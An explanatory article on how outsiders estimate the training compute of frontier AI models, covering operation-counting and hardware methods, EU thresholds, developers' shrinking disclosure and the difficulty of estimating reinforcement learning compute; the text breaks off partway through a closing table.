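# Why the training compute of frontier AI models has become harder to estimate from outside

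## What is training compute, and how do outsiders estimate it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take so many of these that researchers write the totals in shorthand, where 1e24 FLOP means 10 to the power 24 operations. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a different quantity. It measures how fast a chip works, while FLOP measures how much work it has done.)

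A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. Post-training is everything after that. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of the answers they want, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it based on its scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of more than 3,700 machine learning models, uses the term "final training run" for the training that directly produced the released version. A figure for a model's training compute normally leaves out the developer's experiments and abandoned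 attempts.

Outside researchers want to know a model's training compute because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. A record of training compute also helps show how much of AI progress came from more hardware and how much from better methods. In the Our World in Data article *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina (2026) argued that companies already track this figure and should have to publish it.

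Lawmakers also use training compute to decide which duties apply to AI providers. In the European Union, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 1e23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its provider must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content. Above 1e25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Draft international agreements also use training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name thresholds. Their ceilings on permitted training range from 1e24 to 1e27 FLOP, and their thresholds for licensing or monitoring range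 from 1e22 to 1e25 FLOP.

Developers can look up a model's training compute in their own records, but outsiders have to estimate it from either the model's design or the machines used to train it.

### Counting the operations

If a developer publishes the size of a model and the amount of text it read, the estimate is a single multiplication:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

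Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* derives the 6 by counting the operations for one parameter as the model processes one token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the chip multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters, and it involves two calculations in every layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which gives the direction of the update. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the same procedure can continue in the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 and brings the total to 6. Applying the update adds little, because the software usually does it once for a whole batch of text.

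This rule of thumb has exceptions. Some software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, because chips perform them in a single instruction, so an estimate that copies such a count without adjusting it is off by a factor of two. Parameters that a developer freezes during training require about 4 operations per token instead of 6. The formula also omits part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, and that part grows with the length of the text.

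For most large models, this omission makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, tested the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, whose details Meta published. The formula gave 3.8e25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06e25 from a detailed calculation that accounted for text length. Training mostly on very long texts, of 100,000 tokens or more, would require the detailed calculation.

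The word "active" matters more than any of this. Many recent models have a sparse design known as mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. The parameters in the rest do no work on that token, so they do not belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a convenient example because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains both of the necessary inputs. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

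6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give 6e25 FLOP, which is 18 times the correct figure. It would also put the model above the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, when the correct figure is about a third of that threshold.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that training took about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7e24 FLOP over 14.8 trillion tokens. That is about 13% more than the 222 billion per token the rule of thumb gives (6 × 37 billion), and attention probably accounts for a good part of the difference. The rule-of-thumb total of about 3e24 FLOP is still accurate enough for an outsider who wants to know the scale of a training run.

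### Chips, hours and utilisation

The other method needs no knowledge of the model at all. It starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

The first two terms often appear as a single figure, in chip-days or chip-hours. Peak speed is on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak a training run achieves, and it is usually the term estimators have to guess.

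Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of its database documentation that deals with methods, works through the case of ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days' work for a single V100, an Nvidia chip of the time. It gave no number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, as a big company would probably have used in 2020, and at that setting a V100 has a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. With 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed utilisation of 30%:

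2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1e21 FLOP

If the true utilisation had been 50%, the estimate would have been 1.35e22. The guess about utilisation therefore changes the estimate by less than a factor of two, which is tolerable when the models being compared differ by factors of thousands.

Chips run below their peak speed partly because data arrives from memory more slowly than the processor could use it. When thousands of chips work together, they also wait for one another's results, and some calculations cannot begin until others have finished. Epoch AI estimates that large distributed training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of peak, while Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models. Epoch AI also collected figures for individual models, including 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. These rates are for pretraining and do not apply to reinforcement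 learning, where the model spends time generating its attempts token by token and memory tends to limit the chips' speed.

The two methods can be compared on DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining on Nvidia's H800, whose peak is a little under 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. From those figures alone, an outsider who assumed 30% to 50% utilisation would estimate 2.8e24 to 4.7e24 FLOP. Both operation counts above fall within that range.

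A measured utilisation narrows the range. Zhao and colleagues report 39% or 44%, depending on how one counts the operations in attention. The lower value gives 3.7e24 FLOP, exactly what their figure per token gives. This match doesn't independently confirm the operation count, because engineers use such a count to calculate this kind of utilisation. They multiply the operations a model needs for each token by the tokens processed per second, then divide by the peak speed.

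Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's data and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because that avoids having to guess utilisation. The advantage of the hardware method is that it covers everything the chips did, including steps an outsider might not know to count, so Erben and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on the other estimate. They suggest that regulators ask developers for both estimates.

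### How sure the estimates are

The methods described so far use published inputs. When fewer of these are available, estimators have to rely more on assumptions, and Epoch AI uses three grades to show how uncertain the resulting estimates are. Each grade corresponds to a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Grade | True value lies within a factor of | Evidence that earns it |
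|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reports the compute, or reports enough to calculate it, with at most a minor gap such as utilisation |
| Likely | 10 | Some details are ambiguous, and the assumption that fills the gap matters more |
| Speculative | about 31 | Key inputs such as training time and hardware are unreported, and plausible ranges stand in for them |

The factors apply in both directions. A Confident estimate of 1e25 FLOP covers a range from about 3e24 to 3e25, and the range for a Speculative estimate spans nearly a thousandfold. The estimate for MedBERT, a small model for medical records, gets the middle grade because its developers reported training for one week on a single V100 but didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix circuits. Those two details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

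Developers work to a much tighter standard. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines let providers of general-purpose models use any estimation method if they judge the result accurate to within 30%.

Epoch AI's example of the lowest grade is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI bases its estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Erben and colleagues cite a report of approximately 25,000 A100 chips. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives a duration of 90 to 100 days. The A100 has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, a figure that also appears in the earlier forecast *GPT-4 Predictions*. At full speed for 95 days, those chips would have performed 6.4e25 operations. Epoch AI's estimate follows if they ran at about a third of their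 peak, which is an ordinary rate.

If the reports are right, the estimate cannot be very far off. Utilisation anywhere from 20% to 60% would put GPT-4 between 1.3e25 and 3.8e25 FLOP, entirely above the EU's threshold. Yet the Speculative grade covers anything from 7e23 to 6.5e26. Most of that range must come from the possibility that the reports are wrong, which no formula can reduce. Some of it may come from the grading system. Epoch AI gives each model a single grade for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on whichever is least certain, so a compute estimate can be more reliable than its grade implies. In a separate list of large models, Epoch AI grades the same GPT-4 figure "low-precision", one step above "speculative", which suggests that the line between the grades is a matter of judgement.

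The uncertainty also makes it hard to tell which models cross a legal threshold. In that list, from around the middle of 2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models that it estimated at 1e25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it believed were below the line but could not confidently rule out. For several of the 33, it had neither a parameter count nor hardware details, so it inferred the compute from benchmark scores, which is an even rougher method.

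### What counts as an operation, and whose

Even with complete records, two people can arrive at different totals for the same model, because the definition has some play in it.

Compute counts might differ in how they treat numerical precision. Chips can handle numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise but the arithmetic faster, and halving the bits typically doubles the speed. The usual practice is still to count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Epoch AI makes no adjustment for precision, and the European Commission tells providers not to make one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of measurement rules from an industry body, argues that capability depends mainly on the number of operations, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues agree that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only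 marginally better than one trained in 16-bit.

Counting operations equally at every precision therefore seems reasonable when compute is a proxy for capability. It weakens the link between compute and cost, though, because a developer who moves to a lower precision gets more operations out of the same chips. It also makes the hardware method easier to get wrong, because the estimator has to know which peak speed to use. DeepSeek trained V3 partly in 8-bit numbers, which chips of this kind process about twice as fast. An outsider who used the 8-bit peak and the usual 30% to 50% utilisation would have estimated 5.7e24 to 9.5e24 FLOP, roughly double the right answer. Counting operations from the model's design avoids this problem.

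Counting all operations equally may not work for more radical designs. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a type of network that replaces most multiplications with additions of one-bit values, and suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16. However, they derived that number from the energy each operation consumes, which is a different measure from the number of operations.

There is also no settled rule for which work counts toward a model's training compute. Nearly everyone includes pretraining and leaves out experiments that the developer threw away. For V3, DeepSeek counted the pretraining hours, 119,000 chip-hours for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training, but excluded earlier research and test runs. The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission also leave out calculations that a developer repeats only to save memory, although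 a raw tally of hardware activity would include them.

Counting methods differ most over compute used to run or train other models. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, meaning text that a model generated. Epoch AI counts compute for pretraining and post-training but not for generating this data. The European Commission counts the compute for generating it when the data is not publicly accessible, even for samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission does not count compute used to train a larger model from which the new one learned, or to train the separate models that score attempts during reinforcement learning. These rules apply when a provider checks whether it has crossed the 1e25 threshold. For models below it, the same guidelines count only compute that directly changes the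 model's parameters.

For years such choices made little difference to the result. Epoch AI estimates that, until recently, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. An outsider who knew only the parameter and token counts could therefore estimate nearly all of the compute.

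## What did developers stop publishing, and when?

In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3, the forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 3.15e23 FLOP. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by Brown, Mann and colleagues, also gives OpenAI's own total of 3.14e23 FLOP in an appendix, so anyone could check the estimate against it.

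In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report of about a hundred pages. It disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it had fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning after pretraining. But it declined to give the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the make-up of the dataset or the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". To show that it had forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller training runs, OpenAI plotted those runs by their compute. The chart gives compute only as multiples of GPT-4's total, so readers can compare the runs but can't work out how much compute any of them used.

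Google began withholding such details at almost the same time. In 2022 its researchers had published the parameter count, the number of training tokens and the chips used for PaLM, then its largest language model. In May 2023 Google withheld the size of PaLM 2, its successor. The first report on its Gemini models, that December, named the types of chip but was vague about how many were used. Data Center Dynamics quoted its phrase "a large fleet of TPUv4 accelerators" (TPUs are Google's own AI chips).

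### What the leading laboratories' reports contain in 2026

Major releases now come with a system card, a long document about a model's safety and behaviour. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has two short paragraphs about how OpenAI trained the model. One describes the data as diverse and filtered, partly to reduce personal information. The other explains that reinforcement learning teaches the model to think before it answers. The section doesn't give the architecture, parameter count, token count or compute. It has slightly less detail than OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which still listed three kinds of data source: the public internet, outside partners, and users or human trainers.

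Developers now write a lot about what a model does but very little about what went into it. The Astra card, for example, has a chapter of more than 25 pages on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning, while the OpenAI contents list puts data and training on page 6 and the next subject on page 7.

The other two laboratories divide their documents in much the same way. In Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, the section on training data and process takes up less than a page. It opens by describing the data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, other datasets and synthetic data. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on model training that starts on page 8, and the next section starts on page 9. Its table of contents lists dozens of safety tests but has no heading for architecture, dataset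 size or compute.

Some information has moved to the public summaries of training content that EU law requires. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives more information about data than the model's system card does. It names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as a source. It also states that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so estimators don't have to consider adding an earlier model's compute.

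The summary is much less useful for the token count, because the form offers only three bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. OpenAI selected the highest band, which would also include DeepSeek-V3, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and a model trained on ten times as many. Developers also report the size of the data rather than the number of tokens processed in training, and they can leave out datasets that keep changing. The counting formula needs the number processed, which is larger if the model trained on some of the text more than once. Google's (2026) summary for Gemini uses the same kind of broad bands.

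At Astra's launch, OpenAI said it had trained the model at a site in Texas on more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip most developers use for AI, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. The table compares this with what developers published about earlier models.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Hardware | Developer's own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | Type of chip | 3.14e23 FLOP |
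| GPT-4 (2023) | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | Up to 16,000 H100 chips | 3.8e25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.8 million H800 chip-hours | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Not stated | More than 10 trillion | More than 100,000 GPUs | Not stated |

### What a missing input does to an estimate

The counting formula multiplies two inputs, so an estimator who lacks either one has to guess it. The compute estimate is then off by the same factor as the guess. If the true parameter count is four times the guess, the true compute is four times the estimate.

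Astra's published facts allow only a rough estimate of its training compute. Suppose the model has between 50 billion and 500 billion active parameters and was trained on between 15 trillion and 60 trillion tokens. These ranges are illustrative, but nothing in the system card or the EU summary contradicts them. The lowest pair gives 4.5e24 FLOP, under half the EU's threshold of 1e25, and the highest gives 1.8e26, 18 times the threshold. An exact token count would narrow this fortyfold range to tenfold, and an exact parameter count would narrow it to fourfold.

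The hardware method has gaps of its own. Of its four inputs, the launch supplied a lower limit for one, the number of chips. Assume that each chip has a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second, which is typical of recent Nvidia models, and a utilisation of 40%. Then 100,000 of them perform about 8.6e24 operations a day:

100,000 × 2,500 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6e24 FLOP

A 30-day run would use 2.6e26 FLOP and a 120-day run 1.0e27. Even the lower figure is above the counting formula's range, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Astra may have more than 500 billion active parameters, or may have been trained on more text. OpenAI may have used all the chips for only part of the time, or may have spent much of the time on reinforcement learning, where chips do less arithmetic per hour. An outsider can't tell which of these explanations is right. The chip count makes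 it very likely that Astra is above the EU's threshold, because on these assumptions the site would pass 1e25 FLOP on the second day.

### Measuring the decline

The most recent count of missing estimates comes from Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's training compute estimates for notable models. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that half of the models had no estimate in December 2026, and that most of those were frontier models. A separate timeline shows only the leading model of each period. Developers have not published a figure for any of these leading models, and almost none from the past year has even a rough outside estimate.

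The figure of one half describes Epoch AI's database on a single date, so it doesn't show a decline by itself. The database also changes as Epoch AI adds models and decides which ones are notable. A year with many small academic models, whose developers tend to publish everything, will look more open than a year dominated by commercial releases. The timeline of leading models is better evidence because it compares similar models over time, but a blank in it can mean either that a developer disclosed less or that the estimators became less willing to guess.

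The second explanation accounts for some of the blanks in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models. OpenAI and Anthropic published neither parameter nor token counts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, but Epoch AI estimated their training compute from benchmark scores, at 3.8e25 and 3.6e25 FLOP. It gave no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The extra work raises their scores, and the method can't separate this effect from the effect of training. Epoch AI also left Gemini 2.0 Pro blank, because training methods had improved since the models it used for comparison and the scores would have suggested too much compute.

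Developers had stopped publishing the facts about their training compute by the spring of 2023, and they were about as secretive in 2024 as in 2025. Between those two years, an indirect method of estimating compute stopped working. Dating the loss of disclosure by the missing estimates would therefore place it around two years too late.

Of the 33 models on the same list, 19 come from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. None of those 19 is among the nine models to which Epoch AI gave its best grade, "high-precision". All eight models with no figure come from OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI could use parameters and dataset size for seven models, all from other companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Huawei and ByteDance. This comparison is firmer evidence than the count of blanks because the same estimators assessed all the models for the same purpose.

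The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores companies' disclosure on a hundred items. Its latest edition, from 2025, found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year, and that training compute was among the subjects companies were least open about. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because its researchers revised the items and scored several companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI.

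Stanford CRFM scores disclosures strictly. The first question in its *Google Transparency Report* is how the company acquired its training data. Google replied that it used most of the methods common in the industry and listed several kinds of content, but it scored zero because it did not identify the methods. That seems the right standard for compute as well, where phrases such as "a large fleet" are true but don't help anyone make an estimate.

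### Who still publishes

Most of the usable figures now come from developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2024 Meta and DeepSeek published both inputs to the counting formula, the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, and Chinese developers were still publishing them in early 2026. When Z.ai released GLM-5 that February, it reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens of pretraining data, which gives an estimate of about 6.8e24 FLOP.

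Open-weight developers can withhold less, because the files they release contain every parameter and a description of how the parts fit together. From these, a user can work out the number of active parameters, one of the two inputs to the formula, even if the developer never mentions it. The other input, the number of training tokens, is not recorded in the files, and a developer can release a model without disclosing it. Open-weight developers keep most details of their training data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

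What a developer publishes seems to depend more on the product than on the company. Google gives the sizes of its open Gemma 4 models. vLLM, a project that makes software for running such models, noted at their release that one has 31 billion parameters. Google built Gemma 4 from the same research as Gemini 3. Customers can use Gemini 3 Pro only through Google's services, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists TPUs as the hardware but not how many were used.

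Outsiders therefore know most about models just behind the frontier. In a ranking from 1 September 2026 that Mozilla reproduced, based on combined benchmark scores, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Compute figures for open-weight models are a useful guide to how much compute training a capable model can take. Outsiders can't use them to determine how much the leading models used, because a closed developer may have reached a higher score with much more compute or with better methods.

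### The reasons for withholding, and the replies

In 2023, OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for publishing less. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that year that competition was the more important reason for the moment, but that he expected safety to matter more as models became more powerful.

The concern about competition had some basis. After OpenAI published the details of GPT-3, Meta trained a family of models called OPT to roughly match it in size and performance. The largest had 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. A rival that knows a successful model's design can skip many expensive experiments. The safety argument rests on the same effect, because details that help a competitor also help a careless or malicious developer, and may speed up a race between developers.

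Both arguments are stronger for architecture, data and training methods than for a single compute total. A total of 3e26 FLOP could come from training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, or one with 250 billion on 200 trillion, so a rival would learn the size of the run but not how the developer had designed it. A competitor who had estimated the parameter count another way, perhaps from how fast the model writes, could use the total to work out the number of tokens. The total would also show how much compute a rival needs to match. Rounding it would make the token estimate less precise, but rivals would still know roughly how much compute they needed.

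Bachler and colleagues reply that publishing the total would take no new reporting system, which answers any complaint about the effort involved. How much a rival would gain from the total is a harder question, and companies have offered little evidence either way. They have become more willing to publish some measures of progress. Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) described the first such data from OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose different units.

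A reader of Ritchie's article objected that companies would count operations differently, so their published figures would not be comparable. Companies would need a common rule for disputed cases, such as synthetic data. For pretraining, however, the usual disagreements over counting change a total by tens of per cent, or at worst by a factor of about two. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and most of the past year's leading models have no outside estimate.

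## Why is the compute used in reinforcement learning hard to see?

To estimate pretraining compute, an outsider needs two numbers, active parameters and training tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text during training, so the token count isn't the size of a dataset. It depends on settings that most frontier developers keep private. Estimates based on hardware don't work very well either, because chips run further below their peak speed in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, by an amount outsiders can only guess.

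### One step of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek has published more about its reinforcement learning than most developers have. It released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a forerunner, R1-Zero, to reason by applying reinforcement learning alone to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3. In each training step, the model received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming and made 16 attempts, called rollouts, at each. A rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 late in training.

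A program then scores the rollouts. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests. The training software compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same question by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If 4 of the 16 rollouts are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The software then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right rollouts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, and the next step begins with new questions.

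Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2 operations per active parameter. Training on that token takes a forward and a backward pass, the same 6 operations as in pretraining. Together they make 8:

RL compute ≈ 8 × active parameters × tokens generated

tokens generated = steps × tasks per step × rollouts per task × average rollout length

The 8 is approximate. Long rollouts need more computation for attention. DeepSeek also penalised the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself, which adds about 2 operations because that copy must process every rollout too. A developer who trains on the same rollouts several times adds 6 for each extra pass. These corrections matter less than the token count, which is the product of four settings. An estimator who guesses twice the true value for each setting will overestimate the compute by a factor of 16.

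### What the formula leaves out

Developers also generate rollouts that they never train on. If all 16 attempts at a question are right, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them, so it makes sense to remove easy questions beforehand. Nvidia did this for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a smaller model in the same family first answered every question eight times, and Nvidia dropped those it got right at least six times.

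Discarding rollouts can add a little compute or a lot, depending on how many a developer discards. A discarded token takes 2 operations per parameter, because the model generates it but isn't trained on it. If a developer discards half of its rollouts, it uses 10 operations per parameter for each token it keeps, instead of 8. If it keeps one rollout in ten, it uses 26 operations per parameter for each token it keeps.

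Some training steps also don't contribute to the released model. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes how Microsoft applied reinforcement learning to a model with 14 billion parameters. Its charts cover 125 steps, but Microsoft released the version from step 90, which had the best score on a mathematics test. An outsider with access to the hardware records would see all 125 steps, including the 35 that came after the released version.

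Scoring can require a separate model. Nvidia used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether each of Ultra's answers matched the correct one. If the judge processed every token of every rollout, it would add about 7% to the operations (2 × 70 billion per token, against 8 × 253 billion), and less if it processed only the answers. For questions without a checkable answer, DeepSeek scored R1's responses with reward models of the same design as R1. A grader of that size adds about a quarter to the operations when it processes the full rollout, though DeepSeek used this kind of scoring only in the last 400 steps of R1's training.

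Tool use makes the total even harder to estimate. OpenAI and xAI both trained their 2025 reasoning models to browse the web and run code during reinforcement learning. The model must process the text a tool returns, at 2 operations per parameter per token, and a model that reads several web pages to answer one question may read far more than it writes. The chips may also be idle while a program runs or a page loads, which adds chip-hours but no operations.

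### Why chip-hours say less

In pretraining, all the text already exists, so a chip can fetch a block of parameters from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens. In a rollout, each token depends on the one before, so the chips have to fetch the active parameters again for every new token. Each fetch can serve all the rollouts in progress at the same time, but this batch shrinks as the short ones finish, and towards the end many chips may be generating only a few long rollouts. The arithmetic units spend much of this time waiting for data from memory.

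To convert operations into dollars, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. Its appendix gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning. One of the two reinforcement learning ranges may be a mistake, but neither is obviously wrong.

Suppose an outsider learns that a developer ran 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of about 1,000 trillion operations per second, for 30 days. If the whole month went to pretraining, Epoch AI's utilisation range gives 3.9e24 to 9.1e24 FLOP. If it went to reinforcement learning, the estimate is 1.3e24 to 5.2e24 FLOP, or as little as 2.6e23 if utilisation was 1%. Even with an exact count of chip-hours, the estimate spans a 35-fold range if the outsider doesn't know how the developer divided the month.

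Llama-Nemotron Ultra is a real example of this problem. *Llama-Nemotron* reports about 140,000 H100-hours of reinforcement learning for reasoning, which would be 5.0e23 FLOP at full utilisation. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation, as in pretraining, and got 1.5e23 FLOP, which it rounded to 1e23, but it noted that utilisation could be different for reinforcement learning. The same hours give 2.5e22 to 1.0e23 FLOP at 5% to 20% utilisation, and 5e21 to 5e22 FLOP at 1% to 10%.

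Nvidia's speed figures favour the lower estimates. Generation took up most of each step, and Nvidia made it 1.8 times faster, partly by switching to 8-bit numbers. The peak speed was 32 tokens per second "per GPU per prompt", which is an ambiguous unit. If it means that each chip produced at most 32 tokens a second, then 140,000 hours yielded no more than 16 billion tokens. At 8 × 253 billion operations per token, that is at most 3.3e22 FLOP, or a utilisation of about 6% or lower. The same report mentions more than 90% GPU utilisation, but in a passage about fitting the model into memory, and it can hardly mean the share of peak arithmetic speed.

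Reinforcement learning was a tiny part of Ultra's training by any of these estimates. Even the highest is 0.4% of the about 4e25 FLOP that Meta had used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The same doubt about utilisation would matter much more for a model with a larger share of reinforcement learning.

Outside estimates of reinforcement learning compute often have no reported chip-hours to start from. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the compute used to train several small open reasoning models. One developer reported 3,800 hours on A100 chips and another reported 96 hours on the less powerful A40. Where developers reported nothing, the paper estimates the hours from the official training scripts. For one model of 1.5 billion parameters, it takes the generation time of a 7-billion-parameter version and scales it by size. Outsiders can't do the same for a frontier model from OpenAI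 or Anthropic, because they don't have the training scripts.

### The estimate for DeepSeek-R1

The best-known outside estimate of reinforcement learning compute is in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. The paper that accompanied the model's release showed about 8,000 training steps and rollouts that averaged around 4,000 tokens over the course of training. It gave neither the number of questions per step nor the number of rollouts per question. Epoch AI filled these in from earlier work by DeepSeek, at 1,024 questions and 64 rollouts:

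8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2 trillion tokens

Multiplying by 37 billion active parameters and 8 operations gives 5.9e23 FLOP, close to the published estimate of 6.1e23. That is about 20% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

Epoch AI also multiplied by 8, but for a different reason. DeepSeek's attention design increases the arithmetic needed for generation, so Epoch AI counted 4 operations for generating each token instead of 2. It added 4 for the backward pass but left out the second forward pass, which training software normally has to run. Including that pass would make the total 10 and raise the estimate by a quarter.

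Epoch AI called the two guessed settings the biggest source of uncertainty, and suggested that the true number of questions might be 512, which would halve the result. It also checked the estimate against generation time and price. At 50 tokens per second, DeepSeek could have generated 8,000 rollouts of 4,000 tokens one after another in seven or eight days, so the run was feasible. DeepSeek charged customers between $0.30 and $1.10 per million tokens, so generating 2 trillion tokens would have cost at most $0.6 million to $2.2 million, in line with Epoch AI's figure of about $1 million for the whole stage.

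Neither test could have revealed a mistake in the guessed settings. The length of a run depends on the number of steps and the length of the rollouts, and hardly at all on how many rollouts the chips generate at the same time. The price test used the same figure of 2 trillion tokens as the estimate.

The fuller version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the real settings, and they are much smaller: 32 questions per step, 16 rollouts per question and 10,400 steps. R1-Zero therefore trained on about 5.3 million rollouts, where Epoch AI had assumed 524 million. At 4,000 tokens each, they come to 21 billion tokens and about 6e21 FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining. The true average was probably higher, because rollouts grew longer as training went on. But even if every rollout had reached the maximum length, the total would have been 211 billion tokens, a tenth of what Epoch AI assumed. With a rough allowance for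 attention over such long texts, that is about 1e23 FLOP, or 3% of pretraining. (DeepSeek later published its chip-hours as well, which allow a separate check.)

R1 went through further rounds of reinforcement learning, so R1-Zero's total doesn't include all the compute used for R1's reinforcement learning. Epoch AI had allowed for this by suggesting that a cautious reader double its figure. The error in the number of rollouts was many times larger than that allowance, and it came from a reasonable assumption about DeepSeek, which had disclosed more than its rivals.

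### What benchmark scores say about reinforcement learning

Microsoft's model took less compute than either of the others. It made 8 attempts at each of 64 mathematics problems per step, for 90 steps, on 32 chips. Epoch AI read an average length of about 10,000 tokens per attempt off a chart in the report, which gives 460 million tokens in total. Using 6 operations per parameter per token, it estimated 4e19 FLOP; using 8 gives 5e19. Microsoft published the number of attempts and the length limit, so the estimate can't be far wrong. Even if every attempt had reached the limit of about 31,700 tokens, the total would have been under 2e20 FLOP.

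| Model | Main evidence | RL compute | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first estimate | Step count and rollout length, with guessed rollout numbers | 6e23 FLOP | About 20% |
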